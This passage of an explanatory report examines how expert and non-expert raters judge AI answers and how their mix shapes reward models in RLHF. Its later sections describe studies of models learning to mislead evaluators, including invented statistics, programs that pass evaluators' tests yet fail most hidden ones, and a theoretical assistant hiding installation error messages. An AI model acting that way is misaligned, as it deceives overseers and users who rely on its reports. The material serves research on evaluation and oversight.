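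An example in *CARE-Bench* (2026) shows that an answer can contain the right advice and still fail its reader. A dizzy user asked for help and got a response with relevant medical content. The one thing the user needed to do next was supply some missing information, but the response didn't ask for it until the very end. A clinician reviewing the response would see the request, but a dizzy person might stop reading before reaching it.

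To spot an error, reviewers may also need to know who asked the question. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, points out that the same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. A specialist who sees only the question and the answer may be unable to tell which user asked.

### Gaps that experts fill

Experts can also overlook weaknesses in their own field, perhaps because they know how to repair them. In an earlier experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts scored research ideas about language models without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced them, and rated the model's ideas higher. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed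 the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter, but they reviewed both kinds of idea, so strictness alone would not explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further.

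The reviewers' comments suggest that the first group, who judged the projects before the experiments were run, often assumed the method would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," one wrote. This group almost entirely overlooked the problems that reviewers of the finished projects complained about, such as weak comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures of success and high computing costs.

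Experts missed some of these problems because nobody could have known how the experiments would turn out. But they could have questioned the choice of measures and comparisons in advance, because it is part of an experiment's design. Experienced researchers know how to run a proposed experiment well, so they may read missing details into a vague plan. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

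Some AI ideas also called for expensive evaluations. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's outputs, and early reviewers specifically praised this part. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer said this made the results hard to trust. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the main result.

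### What experts look for

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals, four published examples from the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated system. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if much of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

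When an expert gave a document a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of all the documents, and lowered the score below 4 in six others. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in another six.

One confirmed case was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the four examples from the earlier experiment. Its method matched a 2023 paper's step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The experts in that experiment, who were scoring novelty, feasibility and other qualities, did not identify the copying. Gupta and Pruthi think they missed it because they were not actively searching for a source. Similarly, the NASA scientists found invented citation details once a checklist prompted them.

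People told to look for plagiarism can see too much of it. In four cases, the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The study shows that experts can approve a copied method as new when their task is to rate it, but it does not show whether AI proposals copy more than human ones, because the experts judged no human-written proposals.

Professional translators miss errors even when their only task is to find them. Riley and colleagues found that translators added many error marks when they reviewed their own earlier marks, and even more when they reviewed a colleague's. The marks added to a colleague's work equaled 59% of the original number for Chinese to English and 55% for English to German. Some of the extra marks probably reflect different standards rather than missed errors, because translators also deleted a colleague's marks about twice as often as their own.

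Existing marks can also mislead reviewers. The researchers added false marks for major errors to words that no translator had marked. Reviewers removed most of them but left 13% unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few reviewers were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 79% of the false marks. The median reviewer kept 9% for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German. Showing experts a list of suspected errors may therefore help them find more errors, but some experts will accept mistakes in the list.

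### Where expertise runs out

Checking an answer can require several kinds of knowledge, and one expert rarely has them all. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch diary app for people living with cancer or its after-effects. GPT-4o combined each user's records of sleep, mood and activities with information from a cancer website to give lifestyle advice. Nineteen users rated the advice they received, six cancer information specialists rated 50 answers, and two developers checked ten answers in detail.

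The developers found that 21% of the model's claims about users' diaries did not match the data. The model often reported a pattern despite strong counterexamples, and sometimes reported one that did not exist. Yet users rated the advice an average of 3.9 out of 5 for fitting their situation, and the specialists rated it 4.0 for correctness. Neither group mentioned serious errors of this kind in their comments.

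The specialists could not have noticed these errors, however much they knew about cancer, because the researchers withheld the diaries to protect users' privacy and asked the specialists to judge only the general advice. The users could have checked the claims against their own records, but may have accepted whatever sounded familiar. Ng and colleagues did not have all three groups judge the same answers, so it is unclear how many false claims the users saw.

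One user raised a problem that the specialists and developers would have struggled to find. The app had suggested seeking help from friends and family, which was reasonable advice for cancer patients in general but wrong for this user, who found social activities tiring.

The specialists noticed a usability problem that the users did not. In 22 of their 79 comments, they said that the advice was not written in basic enough Dutch, although users had found it easy to follow. The researchers suspect that the users in their sample were better educated than patients in general. Cancer information specialists explain things to patients for a living, so their expertise includes plain language, which a dietitian's or a mathematics teacher's may not.

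### Disagreement among experts

When two experts disagree about an answer, one may have missed an error, or they may want different things from the answer. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined how often experts agree about emotional support. Three communication experts rated 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another responded. They used four existing or new rating schemes, with 21 questions in total, and applied each scheme to a different set of conversations.

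The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of conversations that one expert scores *i* and the other *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. A value of 1 means the experts agree perfectly, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

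Agreement depended heavily on the question. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for whether a response offered practical advice, which is easy to point to in a text. For whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, two experts agreed fairly well (0.62), but the third agreed much less with either of them (0.26 and 0.29). This suggests the third expert understood the question differently. The experts had little training in the rating schemes, and Kumar and colleagues expect that more training would have raised their agreement.

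*What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar spread for replies offering emotional support. Two experts agreed closely on how much a reply soothed the person (0.80) but far less on how much it endorsed what the person had said (0.40). In the cancer study, the specialists agreed moderately about correctness (0.60 on a related measure) but hardly at all about tone (0.15).

Disagreement is more likely to signal error when it shrinks after a second look, as it did among the translators. Outside facts can also settle a dispute, and the researchers who wrote the source papers settled some of the plagiarism scores this way. When neither happens, the experts' reasons matter more.

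In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses about mental health, using the same instructions and a detailed rubric. Their agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences were systematic, and in interviews each psychiatrist explained them through a coherent clinical philosophy. This is good evidence that they weren't simply careless, but it doesn't show that all three approaches are equally safe, because a psychiatrist can apply a mistaken approach consistently. Comparing the safety of the approaches would require evidence about patient outcomes.

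The person who received a response may be the best authority on some questions about it. In one of Kumar and colleagues' rating schemes, raters judged whether a response would make someone feel understood, accepted or cared for. On six of its nine questions, crowd workers' ratings were closer than experts' to the recipients' own reports, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The experts may have been judging whether a response followed good practice rather than how it felt to the recipient.

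But the crowd workers may have matched the recipients because both groups rated generously. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and recipients may have been generous out of politeness. Crowd workers' ratings were also less consistent on responses that the experts considered dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The experts objected that one such response, which began "Yea, we all wish things were different", treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through.

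## How the mix of raters enters preference data

Domain experts and non-experts notice different errors in the same answers, but a reward model usually learns from their combined votes. The preferences it learns depend on how many of each took part and on whether the non-experts' mistakes are random or mostly favour the same wrong answer.

### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a number, its reward *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. For two answers, A and B:

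$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Raters choose B half the time if the rewards are equal, 73% of the time if B's reward is 1 higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher.

A developer has the votes and wants the rewards, so training runs the formula backwards. Suppose a share *p* of raters chose B, and write *d* for the gap *r*_B − *r*_A. Training looks for the gap that makes the votes most likely, which means minimising the average loss

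$$L(d) = -p\,\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(*d*) − *p*. It reaches zero when σ(*d*) = *p*, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The learned gap is therefore the log odds of the vote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of loss to train the reward model for InstructGPT. The loss contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no information about the rater.

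InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 comparisons. If a rater misunderstood the subject and ranked the only correct answer last of nine, eight of those comparisons would have favored a wrong answer over it. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from one ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling all the comparisons together made the reward model overfit. They fixed the overfitting by processing each ranking as a unit, but all the comparisons in a ranking still reflected one rater's opinion.

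### Adding the rater's reliability

A single reward gap cannot explain why a cardiologist and an accountant vote differently on the same two answers. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a version of the model that multiplies the gap by a number for each rater's competence. If that number also depends on the question, the formula becomes

$$P(B \succ A \mid s, x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_{s,x}\,(r_B - r_A)\bigr)$$

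where *s* is the rater and *x* the question. A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with β = 0 is tossing a coin. A rater with β = −1 prefers the worse answer as strongly as a fully reliable rater prefers the better one.

Shejole and colleagues call this last rater "adversarial", but an honest person can have a negative β on a question where the wrong answer looks better. They also give each rater a single β for all questions. A tax adviser might have a β of 0.9 on tax and −0.3 on cardiology, and averaging the two would make the adviser look mildly trustworthy on both.

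Some models of rater quality don't allow negative values, so even the worst rater picks the better answer half the time. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), ability ranges from random to perfect, and the share of correct labels depends on both the rater's ability and the difference between the answers. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) assumes that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. This reasonably describes raters who are bored or in a hurry, but not a group that prefers the wrong answer 65% of the time.

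A parameter for each rater can serve a purpose other than measuring reliability. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, uses such parameters to smooth the labels while preserving differences between clinicians. These differences are not always errors, as the three psychiatrists with different clinical philosophies showed.

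Researchers can estimate β from the votes, but a developer who treats all raters as the same in effect sets every β to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare two answers to a specialist question. Answer A is polished but wrong, and answer B is plain but right. In this invented example, non-experts choose B 35% of the time and experts choose it 90% of the time.

If the developer asked only experts, B would lead by ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20. If experts make up 10% of the raters, B's share of the vote is

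$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.35 = 0.405$$

The learned reward is then higher for A than for B by ln(0.595/0.405), or about 0.38, even though the experts strongly prefer B.

The developer also cannot tell from the total vote that a tenth of the raters strongly disagreed with the rest. A uniform group of raters who all found the answers nearly equal in quality could have produced the same 40.5% for B.

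Taking a majority vote first makes the problem worse. If the developer draws five raters independently, their majority picks B only about 33% of the time. About 59% of these panels contain no expert, and experts form a majority in fewer than 1%. A reward model trained on the majority votes would favour A by about 0.73, nearly twice as much as one trained on the individual votes.

For B to win more than half the votes, the share of experts *q* has to satisfy

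$$0.90q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.5$$

so experts must exceed about 27% of the pool. But if the non-experts were only guessing, B would win 54% of the votes with 10% experts, and any share of experts above zero would put B ahead in the long run.

In the table, experts are always 10% of the pool, and only the rate at which non-experts choose B changes. A negative lead means the reward favours A.

| Non-experts choosing B | B's share of all votes | Learned lead for B | Majority of 5 picks B | Majority of 101 picks B | Share of experts B needs to win |
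|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.16 | 57% | 79% | Any above zero |
| 45% | 49.5% | −0.02 | 49% | 46% | 11% |
| 35% | 40.5% | −0.38 | 33% | 3% | 27% |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 | 13% | Almost never | 43% |

When non-experts guess at random, their votes dilute the experts' preference without reversing it, so collecting more votes makes the response experts prefer more likely to win. If non-experts share a mistake, their votes can reverse the overall preference, and collecting more votes then makes that response less likely to win.

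Real tasks probably fall in different rows. The crowd workers who scored Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues barely distinguished between the systems, which looks more like guessing. The crowd workers who rated imitation models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's may have been responding to the same confident style, which would be a shared error.

The formula can describe the non-experts' 35% in two ways. One is to give them a β of about −0.28, which implies that they prefer the worse answer whenever they face a question like this. The other is to use a model by Ferrara and colleagues, summarised by Shejole and colleagues, that adds a bonus to answers in a certain group. If the group is "polished answers", a bonus of about 2.8 for A also brings the non-experts' votes for B down to 35%.

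These descriptions make different predictions about other pairs. If both answers were polished, the bonus would cancel out and the non-experts would choose the right one 90% of the time. With a negative β, they would still tend to choose the wrong one. The bonus fits people who know something about the subject but are swayed by style. The developer could help them by giving both answers the same style, but this wouldn't help people who hold a false belief about the subject.

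### Why agreement is not correctness

Developers often have no answer key, so they check raters against one another or against their own labels. In the worked example, this penalises the experts. On the question about A and B, a non-expert would agree with a randomly chosen member of the pool about 53% of the time and an expert only 42%. If the developer treated a large panel's verdict as the correct label, non-experts would match it 65% of the time and experts 10%.

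Some early quality checks relied on agreement among raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how the data company Scale AI taught the task to a few trusted raters and built a benchmark from items on which several of them agreed. The company sometimes also compared raters' work with a small number of labels from the researchers. If the trusted raters share a misconception, the benchmark contains it.

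Screening can therefore remove experts unintentionally. Suppose a hypothetical test has 100 pairs and raters must agree with the researchers on 75% of them to pass, the same figure as InstructGPT's soft cut-off. On 90 ordinary pairs, an expert and a non-expert both agree with the researchers 80% of the time. On the other ten, the researchers chose a polished wrong answer. The expert agrees with them on one of these and fails with 73%, while the non-expert agrees on six or seven and passes with about 78%.

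There is no evidence that InstructGPT's screening removed specialists in this way. The screening focused on sensitive content and on how candidates ranked answers. It also didn't lead to unusually high agreement. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the test.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned only the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. This is good evidence that the preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals, but not that the preferred answers were correct, because a mistake common to all five groups would not lower accuracy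 on the held-out group.

Models can also agree with each other without being right. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, but the models tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. So on more than a fifth of the summaries, these two models must have agreed with each other but not with the label. Some of those labels may have been wrong, since the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

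Models of rater reliability have the same problem. In these models, votes depend only on a rater's trust value, β, multiplied by the reward gap. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that this product stays the same if every reward and every trust value changes sign. If two groups consistently vote in opposite ways, the votes fit equally well whether the larger group is reliable and the smaller one reversed, or the other way round. Assuming that most raters are right would decide between these explanations, but that assumption is false in the worked example. The developer needs information from outside the votes, such as a few questions with known answers.

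Agreement between raters is still useful for finding careless raters and unclear instructions. It is better evidence of correctness when raters reach the same verdict by different methods, such as one recalculating a dose and another looking it up.

### Who the raters have been

The most detailed public accounts of raters are from 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that about half were Southeast Asian and 17% were American, three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. These figures don't show which subjects the raters studied.

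A small number of people can supply much of the data. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors produced the demonstrations and comparisons, and five of them provided about half. If one of those five had been wrong about some subject, the error could have appeared many times in the data and looked like a pattern.

Anthropic's 2022 project used American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk with "master" status, which is based on past performance on the platform, not education. It later added workers from Upwork. More than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic did not select workers based on agreement in their ratings, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

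These workers wrote prompts on any topic they liked, so a specialist question entered the data only if one of them thought of it. Anthropic also dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest level of preference, and weighted the rest equally. This would have removed a comparison in which a specialist hesitated between two flawed answers, but kept one in which a non-expert was confidently wrong.

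Companies disclosed much less in later documents. Chalkidis examined what five companies had published about six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Only the publications from the early GPT, Claude and Llama projects described their human feedback in detail. OpenAI gave no further information about its raters from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 4 mention "data work platforms" that manage workers, but Chalkidis found no details of hiring or training. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about who the raters were.

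Trade secrecy may explain some of this silence. Chalkidis also suggests that companies had shifted their focus to reasoning and other new abilities, had little new to report about human feedback, and were increasingly replacing it with model feedback.

Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), specialists can earn $150 an hour or more.

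凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes the work in detail, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write rubrics, the lists of criteria for scoring an answer, while others score answers against them, write ideal answers, or look for requests the model fails to handle. So a laboratory may employ thousands of professionals without asking them to choose between pairs of answers, and experts' share of its payroll may differ greatly from their share of its preference data.

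Professionals don't always work within their profession either. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing, assessed conversations in which people from Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. She judged tone and whether the chatbot followed instructions. Her background may have helped with that, but it would not have made her an expert on whatever else the users asked about.

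This industry also uses the word "expert" loosely. A Mercor job listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students and to graduates with two or three years' experience in practically any field, and calls the recruits "experts".

Working conditions can undo some of the benefit of hiring real professionals. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots for help, which the data companies forbid. Her employer would still have recorded the result as a human professional's work, although part of the judgement came from a model.

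Workers usually know a project only by a code name and the laboratory only as "the client". If they learn which laboratory it is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, even colleagues. Without figures from the laboratories, outsiders cannot tell whether experts cast 5% or 95% of the votes on medical questions, so they cannot tell whether a real dataset falls above or below a threshold like the 27% in the worked example.

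### What a rater's verdict is for

A higher share of experts is an improvement only if the task requires expertise. In the paper describing InstructGPT's screening, Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence, or have some authority over how the model should behave. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community believes, and these call for different raters.

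| Role | What the verdict tells the developer | Who is qualified | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have chosen | People who judge as the designers do | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | People with the relevant knowledge | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | What its members believe or value | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is offensive |
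| Authority | What a group with standing to decide wants the model to do | A random or representative group | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer |

Raters who provide evidence about facts should have domain expertise. If a pharmacist and a designer disagree about a dose, the pharmacist's verdict gives the designer reason to reconsider. Under the extension model, the designer could overrule the pharmacist, because the aim was to reproduce the designer's view. Coyne allows for an overlap, since designers may want the model to follow an objective standard and should then choose raters who can recognise it.

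Expertise is a poor qualification for authority because a panel of professors would not represent the public, however much its members knew. In the election example, experts can establish who won, but Coyne argues that whether a chatbot should answer is a question of democratic legitimacy, and that their knowledge gives them no special right to decide it.

It is harder to say whether harm is an objective matter. If it is, Coyne argues, the people who can foresee it are often those it would affect, so developers need raters from many different situations. Formal training may matter less than experience. For example, a patient may know better than a doctor how a frightened person would read an overdose warning.

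Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 project as extension because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Selecting raters by their agreement with the researchers fits that aim.

Coyne reads Anthropic's project as treating raters' judgments as evidence. Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, which Coyne takes as a sign that it wanted people who could think about complex questions. But someone can write a sophisticated conversation about heart disease without knowing the right treatment. The appeal to the wisdom of the crowd is also weak on specialist questions that most raters get wrong, because Condorcet's jury theorem favors the majority only when voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

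Coyne also accepts agreement between raters as a check on factual judgements, because it suggests they are converging on a real standard. But as the worked example shows, raters can also agree because they reward polish.

Instructions can mix raters' roles. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's standards. They were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who suspected that a useful-looking answer was wrong might therefore have ranked it differently at each stage.

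Coyne recommends asking separate questions, each with different raters. In the worked example, a developer could ask experts which answer is correct and ask the intended readers which is easier to follow. The majority for A might be right about the writing, and it would do no harm if the developer used it only to judge that. Separate questions would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how to weigh clarity against correctness. Coyne leaves open who should make that decision.

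## What training does with errors raters cannot see

Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 answers wrong, and half of these errors are obvious and half are subtle. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors (18) but only 20% of the subtle ones (4). If they approve every correct answer, they reject 22 answers in total, so the model seems to fail 22% of the time.

Of the 78 approved answers, 60 are correct, 2 have obvious errors and 16 have subtle errors. If training makes the model produce only the kinds of answer that raters approved, in the same proportions, the figures change as follows.

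| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 40% | 23% |
| Failure rate that raters see | 22% | 6.4% |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 50% | 89% |
| False approval rate | 45% | 72% |

In this invented example, training removed 42% of the model's failures, but the raters' verdicts suggested it had removed 71%. The false approval rate rose, even though the raters were as careful as before, because training had removed most of the errors they could catch.

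If domain experts did the rating and caught 70% of the subtle errors, the same training would leave a true error rate of 12%, and the experts would see failures in 8.8% of answers. The resulting model would make about half as many errors as the one trained on non-experts' ratings, but its raters would report more failures. A developer who compared the two models by their raters' reports would therefore choose the one that makes more errors.

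The example treats training as a filter, but reinforcement learning can also change how a model answers questions it can't solve. If the model turned every obvious error into a subtle one and learned nothing else, its true error rate would stay at 40% while the rate raters saw fell from 22% to 8%.

Real raters also reject some correct answers, but wrong approvals do more harm in training because they reward the model's errors. They can also be more common. When models judged other models' answers in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrong approvals made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 test conditions.

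### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. People judged answers that two models gave before and after training. Each model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. The researchers got the right answers to the reading questions from people who had read the passages without a time limit. They checked the programs with unit tests, running them on an average of 34 inputs per problem and checking each output.

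For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

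The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programming evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

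| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' overall error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise is not due to the trained model failing on different questions. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes each time, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model,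 so the result is not explained by a few evaluators who were easily fooled.

In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes changed sides halfway through. After training, the model argued consistently for its wrong answers, picked out passages that seemed to support them, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. On a question about open-access journals, it invented statistics that an evaluator then cited as a reason to agree.

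The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, and contained fewer of the common mistakes programmers look for. One of them passed every test evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

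The study limited evaluators' time and did not compare experts with non-experts. The student programmers had trained in their subject, so the results show that people with subject knowledge can still miss errors when they have ten minutes. The study did not test how many errors more experienced programmers, or the same students with an hour, would have caught.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

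### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes problems in this experiment's code, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they set out to extend it. During training for the reading task, the code cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that roughly 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded right.

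Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. When they ran the original code, by contrast, accuracy fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the model's failure to improve, but the original result seems to have also depended on the older model or how it answered.

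The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this problem explained most of the programming result.

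In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues said that shortening text is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stood by their claim that the experiment illustrated unintended deception.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so there is still good evidence that people approved more of these particular models' wrong answers after training. It is much less certain that ordinary training would produce such models. The repeated experiment suggests that it wouldn't if the model can find the right answer and the reward model is given the evidence. But when non-experts judge specialist answers, the reward may not reflect which answer the evidence supports, even if all the evidence is provided.

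### When evaluators see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of training on feedback from people who see only part of what a model does. They point out that evaluators may also miss a false claim because they don't fully understand what they see.

In the theory, *J* is the average true value of what a model does, and *J*_obs is the average value it appears to have, given what the evaluator sees and believes. The evaluator overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. If *E*⁺ is the average overestimate and *E*⁻ the average underestimate, then

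$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

RLHF pushes the model towards the behaviour with the highest *J*_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** *E*⁺ is higher and *J*_obs is higher. The model looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** *E*⁻ is lower but *J* is lower too. The model gives the evaluator a more accurate picture of its good work, at a cost that makes the work less valuable.

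Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If no behaviour both looks best and is best, training must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the trained behaviour has a higher *J*_obs but a lower *J*, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

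In one of their examples, an assistant handles a software installation while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can install the software normally, install it with error messages hidden, or skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation works half the time and is worth 10 when it does. A failure with an error message is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix, and skipping is worth 0. When the log is blank, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore values a blank log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2.

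| Behaviour | Log on success | Log on failure | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | Success message | Error message | 3 | 3 |
| Install with errors hidden | Success message | Blank | 2 | 4.4 |
| Skip | – | – | 0 | −1.2 |

Training would favour hiding the errors, even though normal installation is better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 2.4. Training would avoid it only if the evaluator believed that a blank log had more than a two-thirds chance of hiding a failure. An evaluator who doesn't know that an assistant can hide error messages would put that chance near zero.

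An evaluator who is too suspicious causes overjustification. Suppose another installation always works, is worth 10 and normally leaves a blank log. The assistant can add a long report, which lowers the value to 8 because the evaluator has to read it. If the evaluator thinks only 30% of blank logs come from successful installations, they would value the installation without the report at 3, and training would favour the long report.

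In both cases, an evaluator with more accurate beliefs about what a blank log means would give better feedback, and domain experts are more likely to have such beliefs. The theory does not predict how large the effects will be in practice. It also defines deception by its effect on the evaluator's beliefs, so a model can meet the definition without anything like an intention to deceive.

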